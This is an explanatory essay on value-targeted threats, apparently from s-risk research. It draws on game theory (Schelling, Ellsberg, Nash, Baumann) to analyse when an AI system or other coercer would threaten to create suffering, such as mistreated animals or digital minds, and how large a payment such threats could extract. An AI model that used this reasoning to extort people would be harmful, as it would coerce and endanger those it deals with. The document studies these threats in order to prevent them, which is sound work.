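# Threats to create what an opponent most disvalues

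## What it means to threaten someone's values

In a threat, one agent (the coercer) demands that another (the target) do something, such as hand over money or give up territory, and says it will otherwise bring about an outcome the target wants to avoid. Most familiar threats concern the target's own body, property or reputation, but a value-targeted threat can concern anything the target cares about, anywhere in the world. If the target cares about animals, for example, a coercer with no interest in animals might threaten to torture ones the target has never seen, because that threat would work on this particular target.

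Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have analysed threats since the 1950s. Value-targeted threats became a separate subject much later, among researchers concerned with advanced AI. These researchers worry that powerful AI systems, or people who command them, may bargain with each other over very large resources. They expect some of those parties to hold altruistic values. If a party considers suffering bad, an obvious way to coerce it is to threaten to create suffering, and the coercer may do so if the party refuses its demands.

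Carrying out a threat to create suffering would, on a large enough scale, be an s-risk, short for suffering risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a research organisation that works on preventing s-risks. Its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's 2016 definition, a risk of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", and sorts s-risks by cause. Suffering can be a by-product, for example if a future civilisation ran scientific simulations so detailed that the creatures in them felt pain. It can arise without any agent's intervention, as much of the suffering of wild animals does. Or someone can cause it on purpose, out of sadism, for revenge, or as a tactic. Carried-out threats are a tactical cause. AI systems in conflict might create suffering this way even though none of them wants it for its own sake.

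Suffering is one of many things a target might disvalue. A target that cared only about the survival of medieval manuscripts would face threats to burn manuscripts, which need not involve hurting anyone.

### Utility, stages and commitment

Game theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The distances between the numbers reflect the agent's choices between gambles. If an agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin flip between A and C, the utility of B is halfway between those of A and C. Utility need not track pleasure or self-interest. An altruist's utility can fall when a stranger suffers, and a computer program can have a utility function if its choices are consistent enough. The scale is arbitrary, since multiplying all of one agent's numbers by ten doesn't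 change its choices. Comparing the target's loss with the coercer's therefore requires normalising their utilities, which means putting them on a common scale by some convention. Tobias Baumann, who has written a good part of the public work on this subject, normalises utilities in *Factors of extortion scenarios*.

The simplest threat has three stages. First, the coercer either makes a demand and names a harm, or decides not to threaten. The target then concedes or refuses. If the target refuses, the coercer either carries out the threat or backs down. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a commercial example in which a competitor tells Bob that she will spend $100 on negative advertising about his business unless he leaves the local market. If he stays and she carries out the threat, she has wasted $100 and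 made things worse for him, by doing something she would otherwise have had no interest in doing.

For the sequence to amount to extortion, the two sides have to rank its possible endings roughly like this:

| Ending | For the coercer | For the target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat (the default) | Better than carrying out a threat | Better than conceding |
| The target concedes | Best | Worse than the default, better than the harm |
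| The target refuses and the coercer backs down | Better than carrying out the threat | Close to the default |
| The target refuses and the coercer carries out the threat | Worst | Worst |

Once the target has refused, inflicting the harm can't change the refusal and still leaves the coercer worse off. A target that sees this will expect the coercer to back down, and will refuse. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, makes this point in terms of subgame perfection, which requires every planned move to be the best one available when it is made. Carrying out such a threat in a single encounter doesn't meet that requirement.

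Coercers get around the difficulty through commitment, which binds an agent to a later action it might otherwise not take. In Clifton's threat game, the coercer must convince the target that it has removed its own option of backing down, or made that option worse for itself. Targets can also commit, for example to a policy of never giving in to threats.

Commitment also separates a threat from a warning. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), an ethical study of threats between states, borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Gunderson. A dancer who tells his partner that he will accidentally step on her foot if she loses the beat is warning her, but if he says he will do it on purpose, he is threatening her. Someone who warns vouches only for a fact, while someone who threatens takes on an obligation to act and also gives an instruction. In a deterrent threat, the instruction is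 to refrain from something. In what the economist Thomas Schelling called a compellent threat, it is to do something, as is usually the case in extortion.

### Extortion, trade and retaliation

Baumann defines extortion, trade and retaliation relative to a default, which is what would have happened if nobody had made a threat or an offer. In trade, both agents change what they do and end up better off than under the default. In extortion, one agent threatens to make the other worse off than under the default unless its demand is met. Carrying out the threat usually leaves the extorter worse off too, or at least no better off. Retaliation also makes both agents worse off, but it is a response to something harmful or uncooperative the other side did.

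Without a default outcome to compare against, extortion has the same payoffs as trade. Suppose Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a smaller loss to herself. If they agree on a price for not pressing it, both do better than if she presses it, just as a buyer and a seller both do better by agreeing on a price than by letting the sale fall through.

Extortion and trade differ in what they encourage people to do afterwards, though. Giving in to extortion makes the target more attractive to extort again, so paying a demand for $10,000 may end up costing far more than $10,000. A customer who pays a fair price encourages merchants to bring more goods. One participant in an online discussion of blackmail said he wants the person making threats to pick somebody else, but wants the trader to pick him.

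Retaliation has a better reputation than extortion, and Baumann thinks the reason is more practical than fundamental. Most agents lose from living in a world where extortion works, but many gain from one where people answer harm with proportionate harm, because the prospect of retaliation keeps others cooperative. He tests the idea on laws that punish people who fail to help in an emergency. A pure egoist would by default not help, so the state is threatening to make him worse off than his default unless he does, which is technically extortion. Yet the average person gains from such laws and regards them as legitimate. One can also describe them as a trade in which everybody promises to help everybody else. Baumann concedes that the distinction is blurry here.

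### Why the default is hard to define

Nobody has found a definition of the default that works in every case. Baumann suggests defining it as what an agent would have done if it were simply maximising its own utility, but he calls the notion vague.

Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, which uses "blackmail" for extortion in general, starts from the everyday idea of doing nothing as the default. A blackmailer gives you two options that are both worse for you than if he had done nothing, whereas in ordinary bargaining the options are better for you than if the other side had done nothing. But once the threat has been made, the default is no longer available. You must choose between giving in and taking the harm, and you can't tell from the value of those options whether you are facing a blackmailer or a merchant. You need to tell them apart because you want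 to refuse the blackmailer and deal with the merchant. Without a default for comparison, a stranger who leaves your car undamaged would count as doing you a charitable favour. Nesov suspects that "blackmail" may not name any simple property of the situation. He hypothesises that your mind has already concluded, by a process it cannot inspect, that you should not cooperate, and that the sense of being blackmailed is how that conclusion feels.

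If he is right, the advice never to give in to blackmail leaves most of the hard work to intuition.

One commenter on the post tried to improve on this by defining the default as whatever the other party would do if they thought you did not respond to incentives. Suppose a man demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond. He is extorting you if he would have saved the child had he thought nothing could make you pay, but he is selling a service if the child means nothing to him. The proposal handles this case well, but another participant objected that an agent who responds to no incentives is not well defined. Another problem raised in the discussion is that people would gain by turning themselves into sadists, because a sadist who was going to hurt you anyway can present his threat as an offer to refrain. One possible reply is to set the default before he changed himself, since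 he would not have done so if he had thought nothing could influence you. But that requires knowing a good deal about how he became the way he is.

Philosophers of coercion face the same problem. Scott Anderson observes in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* that most concentrated work since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay explains coercion by how the victim's situation changes, typically from a "baseline", the situation before the threat. The choice of baseline can determine whether a proposal counts as a threat. Suppose a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a beating in return for some task. This is an offer if the baseline is the usual course of events, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires. Nozick used whichever course of events the recipient would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia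 of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the choice between them depends on what is at issue.

The parties often disagree about what counts as the default. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans treated a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default, while the Soviet Union held that a state may station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Each side could see the other as departing from normal conduct, and a payoff table would not have settled which was right.

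### The definition and its test

A value-targeted threat is a threat to bring about a state of the world that the coercer chose because the target disvalues it, not because it is otherwise useful to the coercer. One test is whether the coercer would still bring it about if the target did not mind. Because this test concerns the coercer's reasons, it usually does not require a baseline for the target.

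*Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay on whether groups with different values could reach a very good future through trade, gives the clearest example. Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. She threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources, which she will then spend on things he does not value at all. If Bob were indifferent to animals, Alice would have no reason to harm any. Unlike a trading partner, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

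An AI system that builds over a habitat because it needs the land may know that people love the place, but it would build there even if nobody cared. The harm is a side effect, and if the system announces its plans in advance, it has given a warning. The announcement would be a threat if the system had cheaper land elsewhere and chose the habitat because conservationists would pay it to stop, even though the construction would look the same. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a case from Gorr (1986) in which Smith watches television, Jones strongly disapproves, and Smith offers to change the habit for a fee. At least one account of coercion would count this as coercive, but by the test it is not a value-targeted threat as long as Smith simply likes television.

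An AI system that destroys a rival's factories usually fails the test as well, because its goal is to leave the rival with fewer factories, however the rival feels about losing them. Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, called this brute force. He contrasted it with the power to hurt, which works on an enemy's wants and fears rather than on its strength. The difference, he wrote, often lies in the intent and not in the instrument. In his example, hunting down Comanches to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion, though the pain might have looked much the same. If the system bombs one factory to make the rival surrender the other nine, it is coercing the rival, but the case is mixed because the lost factory also weakens the rival.

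Withholding help raises the problem of the default again. An AI system that declines to cure a disease because the work is expensive would decline whether or not anyone minded, so if it asks for something in return, it is offering a trade. One that would have supplied the cure anyway, and holds it back only because the sick will give something to get it, is in the same position as the man at the pond. An outsider may be unable to tell the two apart. A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* allows that Alice could threaten to withhold or destroy something Bob values, but judges this less worrying than a threat to cause harm, because harm generally gives more leverage for the same personal sacrifice. On the other side, it notes that the law today typically offers far fewer remedies against someone who threatens to refrain from doing a great deal of good.

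An AI system that hurts a target out of spite would stop if the target did not mind, so it passes the test even though it makes no demand. Schelling pointed out that coercion needs some room for a bargain, because if an enemy's pain were our greatest delight and our satisfaction his greatest woe, each side would simply go on hurting the other. The commenters' proposal about incentives is useful here as a second question, which is whether the agent would still do the harm if it knew from the start that nothing could make the target concede. A spiteful agent would, but Alice would not, because she would have nothing to gain.

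Some agents fall in between. A man who enjoys blowing up cars might demand $10,000 to spare yours, though he would quite like you to refuse. Schelling held that someone who makes a threat must visibly prefer not to carry it out, since otherwise the target will expect the harm whether or not they pay. Nozick objected that a person can make a threat while secretly hoping for resistance. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* reconciles the two by treating Schelling's condition as one about appearances, so feigned reluctance is enough if the target believes it. The bomber's threat is plainly extortion in the ordinary sense, but it is not purely value-targeted, because he would enjoy the explosion itself.

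A threat can pass the test without being wrong, because the test identifies only how the threat influences its target, not whether the coercer has any right to use that influence. When a court threatens a thief with prison as a deterrent, it picks prison because thieves dislike it. The Ultimatum Game is a similar case. In this experiment, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can reject the division, leaving both with nothing. People typically reject unfair splits, which Clifton notes is equivalent to carrying out a threat in a single encounter, since they give up money in order to cost the other player money. Most observers would call that a defence of fairness.

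### Where the idea came from

Schelling's Cold War account of coercion covers most of what it means to threaten someone's values. He observed that inflicting suffering "gains nothing and saves nothing directly", so its only purpose, apart from sport or revenge, can be to influence somebody's behaviour. He added that a coercer must know what an adversary treasures, make clear what conduct would bring on the harm, and assure the victim that compliance will prevent it. He thought hostages represented the power to hurt "in its purest form". His example was Genghis Khan, who forced captives, including his opponents' aged fathers and favourite sons, to march ahead of his army as the first victims of any resistance.

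Daniel Ellsberg had lectured on the same theme in March 1959, and the RAND Corporation reprinted the lecture as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). He described a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener punishes or accepts. Threats are inherently implausible, he remarked, because carrying them out would hurt the threatener or be irrational. He listed four ways for the threatener to make a threat plausible: commit to it irrevocably, put up something to be forfeited by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear (or be) irrational. He called successful blackmail an art and doubted that logic could settle the matter, since each side's estimates of the payoffs are subjective.

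Both men had people and states in mind. CLR extended the analysis to AI systems and to values of any kind. When it began to release its research agenda in December 2019, it introduced the work by claiming that strategic threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by humans with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering (suffering weighted by its probability). CLR gave no figure for this. The agenda, which Clifton wrote, lists extortion among the ways cooperation between AI systems could fail, and treats carrying out threats, much like war, as wasteful for both sides.

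Few others have published work on this. Forethought describes the published writing on threats as very limited because merely learning about the topic can sometimes make threats more likely, so people are reluctant to spread their research widely. Forethought says it has not looked into the issue in much depth, despite its importance, and its footnote on existing discussion names two pieces, one by Clifton and one by Baumann. Clifton raises the same concern about his own research agenda. He writes that a better understanding of credible commitment could make compellent threats more effective and more common, and he cites the argument that some applications of formal theory to Cold War strategy did more harm than good. This caution means that outsiders cannot check unpublished reasoning. The published arguments come from a small group of people who mostly cite one another.

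## Why a coercer might threaten harm instead of taking resources

A coercer that wants Bob's money could try to steal it. Threatening to mistreat animals is less direct, because hurting animals uses resources and makes nobody richer. Whether a coercer would make such a threat depends on its alternatives, which include taking what the target has, threatening to destroy it, and threatening to withhold something the target would like.

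| Option | What the coercer must be able to reach | What it spends | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take assets by force | The assets, past whatever guards them | The cost of the attack, win or lose | Whatever it can carry off or occupy and then use without the target's help |
| Threaten to destroy assets | The assets, though only well enough to wreck them | Little if the target concedes; the cost of the attack if not | Anything the target can hand over or do, if the target minds losing the assets more |
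| Threaten to withhold something good | Nothing of the target's, but it must have something the target wants and expects | Whatever it would have gained by supplying the good | The same, up to what the good is worth to the target |
| Threaten to create something the target disvalues | Nothing of the target's, but it needs the means to make the harm | Little if the target concedes; the resources that go into the harm if not | The same, up to how much the target minds the harm |

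The case for threatening to create harm combines four claims. A target can defend its assets but can't protect everything it cares about. Some of what a coercer wants, such as a vote or continued cooperation, is useful only if the target gives it. The coercer can create the harm with its own resources, on its own territory. Finally, the same resources may hurt the target more if they are used to create what it disvalues than to destroy what it values. These claims come mainly from Schelling, Baumann and Forethought, and some are much stronger than others.

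### Defended assets and undefended values

To seize something, an army has to beat whatever is guarding it, so the strength it needs depends on the opponent's. The ability to hurt people doesn't depend on relative strength in the same way. Schelling observed that opposing strengths may cancel each other, while "pain and grief do not". If two countries can each bomb the other's cities, neither country's bombs shield its own citizens, although fear of retaliation may stop either from attacking first.

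He gave several cases in which one side could hurt the other but could not take what it wanted. The Greeks and Turks on Cyprus were in that position for many years. In Palestine in the late 1940s, Jewish militants could not expel the British, but terrorism caused enough pain and frustration to eventually influence the British decision. Everyone in the 1960s believed that the Soviet Union might destroy people and buildings in Hawaii or Chicago but could not take either place.

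For most of history, though, an army that protected its country's land also protected its people from pain. Schelling pointed out that in the First World War the Germans could not coerce French civilians with bayonets without first beating the Allied troops in between. He called military victory the "price of admission" to the use of violence against a population. Bombers and rockets got past the armies in the Second World War, but in Europe conventional explosives did too little damage to decide the outcome. Nuclear weapons changed this by letting a state do enormous violence to an enemy it had not defeated. So a coercer can bypass a defence and hurt the population behind it only if it has a way to reach them and a weapon that does enough harm.

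A coercer can make a value-targeted threat without the missile if the target cares about things outside its own borders. Alice needs some animals and a way to tell Bob about them, but she doesn't need to get near him or his money.

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann suggests that an agent like Bob could hide or misrepresent its values so that a coercer can't find the threat that would hurt most. This would make it harder to trade, since a trading partner has to know what to offer. Bob could also use force against Alice. If he or a government on his side can enter her farm and free the animals, force protects his values much as it protects his money. The claim that values can't be protected by force therefore holds only if the coercer can operate somewhere the target and its allies can't reach.

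### What only the target can give

Schelling wrote that brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". You can't lead a horse to water by force alone; you have to drag it. A policeman can knock a man out, but then he has to carry him to jail. To make the man walk there, the policeman uses a hold that hurts whenever the man stops.

This is why even victors make threats. Xenophon, the Greek soldier and historian, described a campaign in Asia Minor in which a Persian leader burned the enemy's villages after his side had dispersed their soldiers. The leader then sent prisoners into the hills to tell the inhabitants that unless they came down, settled in their houses and submitted to him, he would burn their villages too and destroy their crops. He already had the land, but he wanted people to live on it and obey him, which more fighting could not achieve.

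In the future negotiations that Forethought has in mind, much of the wealth would be options, claims and contracts over resources that nobody can reach yet, because the essay mostly imagines groups bargaining before anyone has settled much of space. A coercer couldn't seize a galaxy that no one has visited, but a threatened party might sign away its claim to one. Votes could also be worth extorting. Forethought notes that under majority rule, a majority could ban activities that it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly, and a few coerced votes might decide such a question.

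In an example from Baumann's *Heuristics*, Bob has a PhD in place of his $10,000, and Alice has a button that would annul the degree and erase his memory of it. She could hurt him badly, but she couldn't extort him, because he has nothing she wants. Baumann infers that potential targets might build up resources that coercers can't use, though he doubts that this is very practical. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists this among the preparations a target could make, with knowledge as the resource that is useless to coercers and money as the flexible one.

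Bob can't give Alice his doctorate, but if it is in chemistry, she can demand that he spend five years designing drugs for her. Schelling's remark about collaboration applies here too, since a threat might induce a victim to do anything the victim is able to do. To be safe, Bob would have to be unable to do anything useful for Alice, including keeping out of her way. Few agents with any influence over the future would meet that condition. A target that is a computer program may be worse off than Bob, because a coercer might demand a copy of its knowledge.

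A coercer's growing abilities might do more than a target's precautions to make threats pointless. An AI system doesn't need a target's labour if it can do all of the target's work, or votes if it can ignore elections. Fewer things "can be given but not taken" when the coercer is more capable. Some probably remain between rivals of similar ability, since each could still obstruct the other and would value the other's promise not to.

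### Harm on the coercer's own ground

A burglar or bomber has to cross someone else's boundary, which gives the owner a chance to notice and resist. A coercer who does harm on their own property gives the opponent no such chance. Alice, for example, can mistreat her own animals on her own land.

Such a threat may also fall outside the law. Forethought's essay notes that legal systems already forbid extortion and blackmail, but that legal concepts of blackmail typically depend on harm or damage to the victim. If Alice threatens an act that is legal where she lives and does not affect Bob's person or property, it is harder to say how she has harmed him. The essay treats the current state of the law as a sign that an objective line may be very difficult to draw. It also expresses doubt that groups with different values would all agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or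 that such a system would be stable.

A coercer might one day be able to use computers to threaten a target that cares about suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide describes futures with astronomical numbers of digital minds, meaning minds that run as software. It says that these minds could suffer according to some theories of consciousness, but calls this philosophically controversial. If those theories are right, a coercer could produce suffering in its own data centres, and the amount would depend on how much computing power it was willing to use. Otherwise, it would need living creatures, which are slower to multiply and harder to conceal. Even if the theories are wrong, a target that believed them could still be threatened with digital suffering.

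Privacy has a drawback for the coercer, however. If Bob can't see into Alice's barn, he can't tell whether she has any animals, or whether she will leave them alone after he pays. The more thoroughly a coercer shuts out interference, the more trouble it will have showing the target that conceding makes a difference. It could let inspectors in, but then it gives up some of the privacy that made its territory useful.

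### How much harm the same money buys

Forethought says that threats of harm seem to give more leverage than threats to destroy or withhold something good, but it gives no figures to support this.

The claim is plausible as a comparison between harming and withholding. In his original preface to *Arms and Influence*, quoted in Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), Schelling called it a lamentable principle that destroying is easier than creating. A house that takes several man-years to build will burn in an hour, and "poisoning dogs is cheaper than raising them". A country could destroy more with twenty billion dollars of nuclear weapons than it could create with twenty billion dollars of foreign investment. If Alice threatens to withhold a benefit, Bob can lose only as much good as she could have produced, and good things tend to take a lot of resources to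 produce. Forethought also suggests that some bad things may take far fewer resources to make than any good that would compensate for them, though this depends partly on technology that doesn't exist yet.

Schelling's examples, burning a house and poisoning a dog, are both destruction, so they don't help compare creating harm with destroying assets. If the coercer can get at something the target already values, destroying it may well be the cheapest way to hurt the target. Alice would have to buy a barn and animals before she could start mistreating them, whereas an arsonist needs only matches.

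But destruction is also limited, because it can't take more from the target than the target has. In Baumann's button example, Alice spends $500 to destroy all of Bob's $10,000, so spending $5,000 would destroy nothing more. The harm she could do to animals has no such limit, as long as Bob still cares about each additional animal harmed.

Destroying an asset also puts it out of the coercer's reach. If Alice wants Bob's factory and he refuses her demand, blowing it up leaves her without it. If she mistreats animals instead, the factory is still standing and she can make another demand. On balance, creating harm looks better than destruction to a coercer who wants the target's assets intact, or whose target has few assets or guards them well. Forethought's generalisation may well fail when the coercer can easily reach valuable assets.

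### When taking works better

The plainest objection to value-targeted threats is that a coercer uses resources to carry out a threat and gets nothing in return, whereas after a successful raid it would own the proceeds. The history of territorial disputes gives this objection some support.

Altman (2017), in *By fait accompli, not coercion*, counted the ways states gained territory from their adversaries between 1918 and 2016. In 112 cases a state seized land by fait accompli, acting unilaterally and leaving the other side to accept the loss or fight. Only thirteen publicly declared threats got the other side to cede territory over the same period. In Altman's opening example, Russia could have threatened in February 2014 to attack unless Ukraine gave up Crimea, but instead it occupied and annexed the peninsula, gambling that this would not provoke a war.

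The count compares only successes, so it doesn't show how often either method fails, and it omits any threats that governments made in private. Land is also a favourable case for seizure, because an army can occupy it without the owner's help. The figures don't cover assets such as alliances or votes, which an army can't seize. But where an asset can be taken, states have gained it far more often by taking it than by making open threats. A fait accompli also denies the victim the time to prepare that a demand would give. An AI system in a similar position would probably notice the same advantages.

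Attackers do not always keep the land they seize, and seizing it can start a war. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of Altman's book *Taking Territory*, the book uses data on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and shows that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945. It also shows that large conquests have become less common while small, targeted seizures have persisted, with the attacker usually trying to avoid a war afterwards. This matters for the claim about defended assets because a country may be able to retake a small island and still decide that the island isn't worth a war. A coercer facing a strong opponent might therefore be able to take a little at a time without having to threaten anyone's values.

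Strong powers have made threats throughout history. Caesar kept several hundred hostages from Gallic tribes he considered unreliable, although he could beat them in the field. Hitler threatened Austria when nobody doubted who would win. Yet an overwhelmingly strong coercer seems to have the least reason to threaten. Schelling begins his account by observing that a country with enough military force may not need to bargain.

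The strong party may want obedience, like the Persian leader in Xenophon, or it may want to avoid a fight whose result both sides can foresee. In the second case it doesn't need a value-targeted threat, because it can threaten the conquest itself. "Hand over the factory or I'll take it" is believable from an agent that would profit from taking it. Adding a threat to torture some animals would take more resources and might not make the owner give in any sooner.

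### The balance of power that favours threats

How well a target defends his resources can affect whether a coercer steals them or makes a threat. Suppose Bob keeps $10,000 in a safe. Alice could spend $4,000 on a break-in with an even chance of success, for an average gain of $1,000. Or she could demand $1,000 and spend $500 on mistreating animals if he refuses. If she expects him to pay four times out of five, and would carry out the threat every time he didn't, the threat is worth $700 to her on average, so she will choose burglary.

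Now Bob buys a better safe, and Alice's chance of cracking it falls to 45 per cent. The break-in is now worth only $500 on average, while the threat is still worth $700. The threat would be worth less if Alice thought Bob was less likely to pay, and she would break even if she expected him to pay only one time in three. These numbers are invented, and they leave out punishment and damage to Alice's reputation, which would make both methods less attractive.

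Threatening harm works better than seizing resources only if the target can hold on to what the coercer wants, or the coercer wants something that force cannot obtain. The target must also have a reasonable chance of giving in, and the coercer must be secure enough at home that the target can't prevent the harm or retaliate too severely. A small group with a safe hiding place may meet this last requirement without being powerful, and Schelling thought that the terrorist's bullet and the plastic bomb relied on the power to hurt just as nuclear weapons did. Even when all these conditions are met, the coercer might do better by making an honest offer. Baumann notes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that a target can make extortion less attractive by being generally cooperative, because a coercer that threatens it would lose the chance of future trade.

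These conditions fit rivals who can each protect their own territory better than they can invade the other's, but they fit badly once a single AI system is strong enough to take whatever it wants. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, the first AI able to win a competition with other AIs and lock in its goals might determine what happens for a very long time. Such a system might still cause suffering for other reasons, but it would have little left to extort. Value-targeted threats are more likely before any system reaches that position, or if several systems each hold resources that the others can't take.

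## What threats cost the coercer and the target

Alice had to expect Bob to pay one time in three to break even on her threat to mistreat animals. That figure depends only on what she stands to gain and lose, not on how much Bob cares about animals, though his feelings do affect how likely he is to pay.

A target deciding whether to give in compares the threatened harm with what the coercer demands. Even if the coercer can do great harm for very little money, that low cost matters to the target only as a clue to whether the coercer will follow through.

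Baumann's button example shows the difference. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each dollar is worth the same to them however many they have. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she threatens to do so unless he pays her $1,000. The harm is 20 times her cost and 10 times the payment she demands. If she demanded $2,000 instead, the harm would still be 20 times her cost but only five times the payment. If she demanded $1,000 but pressing the button cost her $5,000, the harm would be only twice her cost, but Bob would still have to choose between losing $1,000 and losing everything.

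### Three ratios and two thresholds

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann describes a threat with three ratios:

- r1 is what the coercer gains if the target concedes, divided by what it loses by carrying out the threat. For Alice this is $1,000 / $500 = 2.
- r2 is what the target loses by conceding, divided by the further amount he would lose if the coercer carried out the threat. For Bob this is $1,000 / $9,000 = 1/9.
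- t, the threat ratio, is the harm to the target divided by the coercer's cost of carrying out the threat. Here it is $10,000 / $500 = 20.

Suppose Alice has bound herself to press the button whenever Bob refuses. She gains $1,000 if he pays, which happens with probability p, and loses $500 if he refuses. Her expected gain is positive when 1,000p is greater than 500(1 − p), or when p is greater than 1/3. In terms of Baumann's ratio, the threshold is 1/(1 + r1).

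Bob loses $1,000 if he pays. If he refuses, and believes Alice will press with probability q, he expects to lose $10,000q. He does better to pay when q exceeds 1/10, or r2/(1 + r2). So Bob should pay even if he thinks Alice is probably bluffing, unless he is at least 90 per cent sure. This leaves out the further demands that paying might attract. If giving in now would cost him another $4,000 later, the threshold for paying would rise to one half.

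Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, had applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. The Soviet Union would prefer striking first to waiting if it thought the probability of an American first strike was above a threshold, which he called the "critical risk". This threshold equals the Soviet loss from striking first divided by the Soviet loss from being struck first, with both losses measured against peace. With paying in place of striking first and losing everything in place of being struck first, the formula gives Bob's one in ten. Nobody could estimate the losses or the probability precisely, so Ellsberg wanted to know how far the estimates could shift before the decision changed.

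Baumann's rule of thumb is that extortion works well only if r1 is above 1, r2 is below 1 and t is above 1. The conditions on r1 and r2 amount to saying that each party's threshold is below one half. Changing the demand moves the two thresholds in opposite directions:

| Alice's demand | Chance of payment she needs | Chance of follow-through above which Bob should pay |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 98% | 0.1% |
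| $100 | 83% | 1% |
| $1,000 | 33% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 9% | 50% |
| $9,000 | 5% | 90% |

Bob might well hand over $10 rather than take any risk, as Baumann says. But if Alice is bound to carry out her threat, she would have to be almost certain that he would pay before she risked $500. If she demands $9,000, she can afford to fail most of the time, but Bob has little reason to pay.

When the concession is a sum of money, the condition on t adds nothing to the other two. If the demand is larger than Alice's cost, and the harm is more than twice the demand, then the harm must be more than twice her cost. In Baumann's example, a button would destroy all of Alice's money along with Bob's, so t is 1, but r1 would be only 0.1, which would be enough to deter her. The value of t does show whether any demand would suit the coercer. With a $500 button, any demand between $500 and $5,000 satisfies Baumann's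 conditions on r1 and r2. With a $5,000 button, no demand does, because it would have to be both more and less than $5,000.

The threat ratio t is also harder to measure than r1 and r2. Each of those ratios compares payoffs to a single agent, but t compares Bob's loss with Alice's, so without money as a common measure its value would depend on how we normalised their utilities.

### Nash's variable threats

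Baumann takes the demand of $1,000 as given, but the mathematician John Nash had already proposed a way to predict how much Alice could get. His first theory of bargaining assumed a fixed outcome if the parties failed to agree. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases in which the parties choose that outcome through their threats. Nash derived the solution in two ways, one from axioms about the properties a solution should have and the other from a model of the negotiation. Both derivations appear in the 1950 version of the paper, issued by RAND.

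Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, set out the simpler case in which the parties can pay each other. Each party first declares what it will do if negotiations break down. The two declarations together determine the disagreement point, which is the payoff each party would receive after a breakdown. The parties then maximize their combined payoff and split the gain over the disagreement point equally.

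Bob has no button, so he has nothing useful to declare. Alice declares that she will press hers if talks fail, which would leave her with $9,500 and him with nothing. If they agree, she doesn't press it and they have $20,000 between them, which is $10,500 more than if talks fail. They split that gain equally, getting $5,250 each. Bob therefore ends up with $5,250 and Alice with $14,750, so he has paid her $4,750.

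The same steps work for any amounts. Let H be the harm to the target and C the coercer's cost. Agreement saves H + C in all. The coercer's share of the saving is (H + C)/2, but it is counted from a point C below where the coercer began, so the payment is

(H + C)/2 − C = (H − C)/2.

Alice gains half the difference between the harm and the cost, nearly five times what she asks for in Baumann's version. With a threat ratio of t, the payment is C(t − 1)/2, so a threat earns something only if t is above 1. Baumann thought extortion would probably fail when a threat hurt both sides equally, though he saw no fundamental obstacle to it. In Nash's model, such a threat earns nothing because it doesn't improve Alice's position relative to Bob's.

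The cost to Alice of pressing the button lowers the payment even though she never has to spend the money. Kohlberg and Neyman contrast this with an older measure by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, based on what each party can guarantee for itself. Alice can guarantee herself $10,000 by not pressing the button, while Bob can't guarantee himself anything. Splitting the rest equally gives Alice $15,000 and Bob $5,000, whether pressing the button would cost her fifty cents or all her money. Shapley himself recognized a problem with his measure, which treats a threat that damages both sides like one that damages only the victim.

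### When the harm exceeds what the target owns

Now suppose Alice can spend the same $500 on something Bob minds as much as losing $40,000, such as mistreating animals. He has only $10,000, so the comparison means that he would rather lose all of it for certain than accept more than a one-in-four chance of her doing it.

The threat ratio is now 80, and Nash's formula gives a payment of ($40,000 − $500)/2 = $19,750. Bob can't pay that much, so the predicted payment is everything he owns. Threatening a harm he minds as much as losing $20,500 would be enough to get the same payment.

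Baumann's ratios give a similar answer. If Alice demands the whole $10,000, r1 is 20 and r2 is 1/3. She can expect to gain from the threat even if Bob is only 5 per cent likely to pay, and he should pay if he thinks she is more than 25 per cent likely to follow through. With the original button, the same demand would have been pointless, because Bob would have lost no more by refusing than by paying.

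Alice can't destroy more money than Bob has, so under Nash's formula a threat to his money never gets her more than half of it, however little the button costs to press. If pressing it were free, the payment would rise by only $250, to $5,000. The payment from a threat against his values would also be limited if his concern levelled off, for instance if he minded the thousandth mistreated animal much less than the first.

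Under Nash's formula, a worse harm earns the coercer a larger payment. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, points out that anyone who agrees to divide gains this way therefore rewards others for inventing worse ways to hurt them, since these can influence negotiations without being used. In Diffractor's example, a player gains access to an option that it doesn't care about but that its opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid. The player can then demand $500 for not taking it.

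### How far to trust the predicted payment

The figure of one half comes from assuming that the two parties split equally whatever they save by agreeing. Other assumptions give very different answers.

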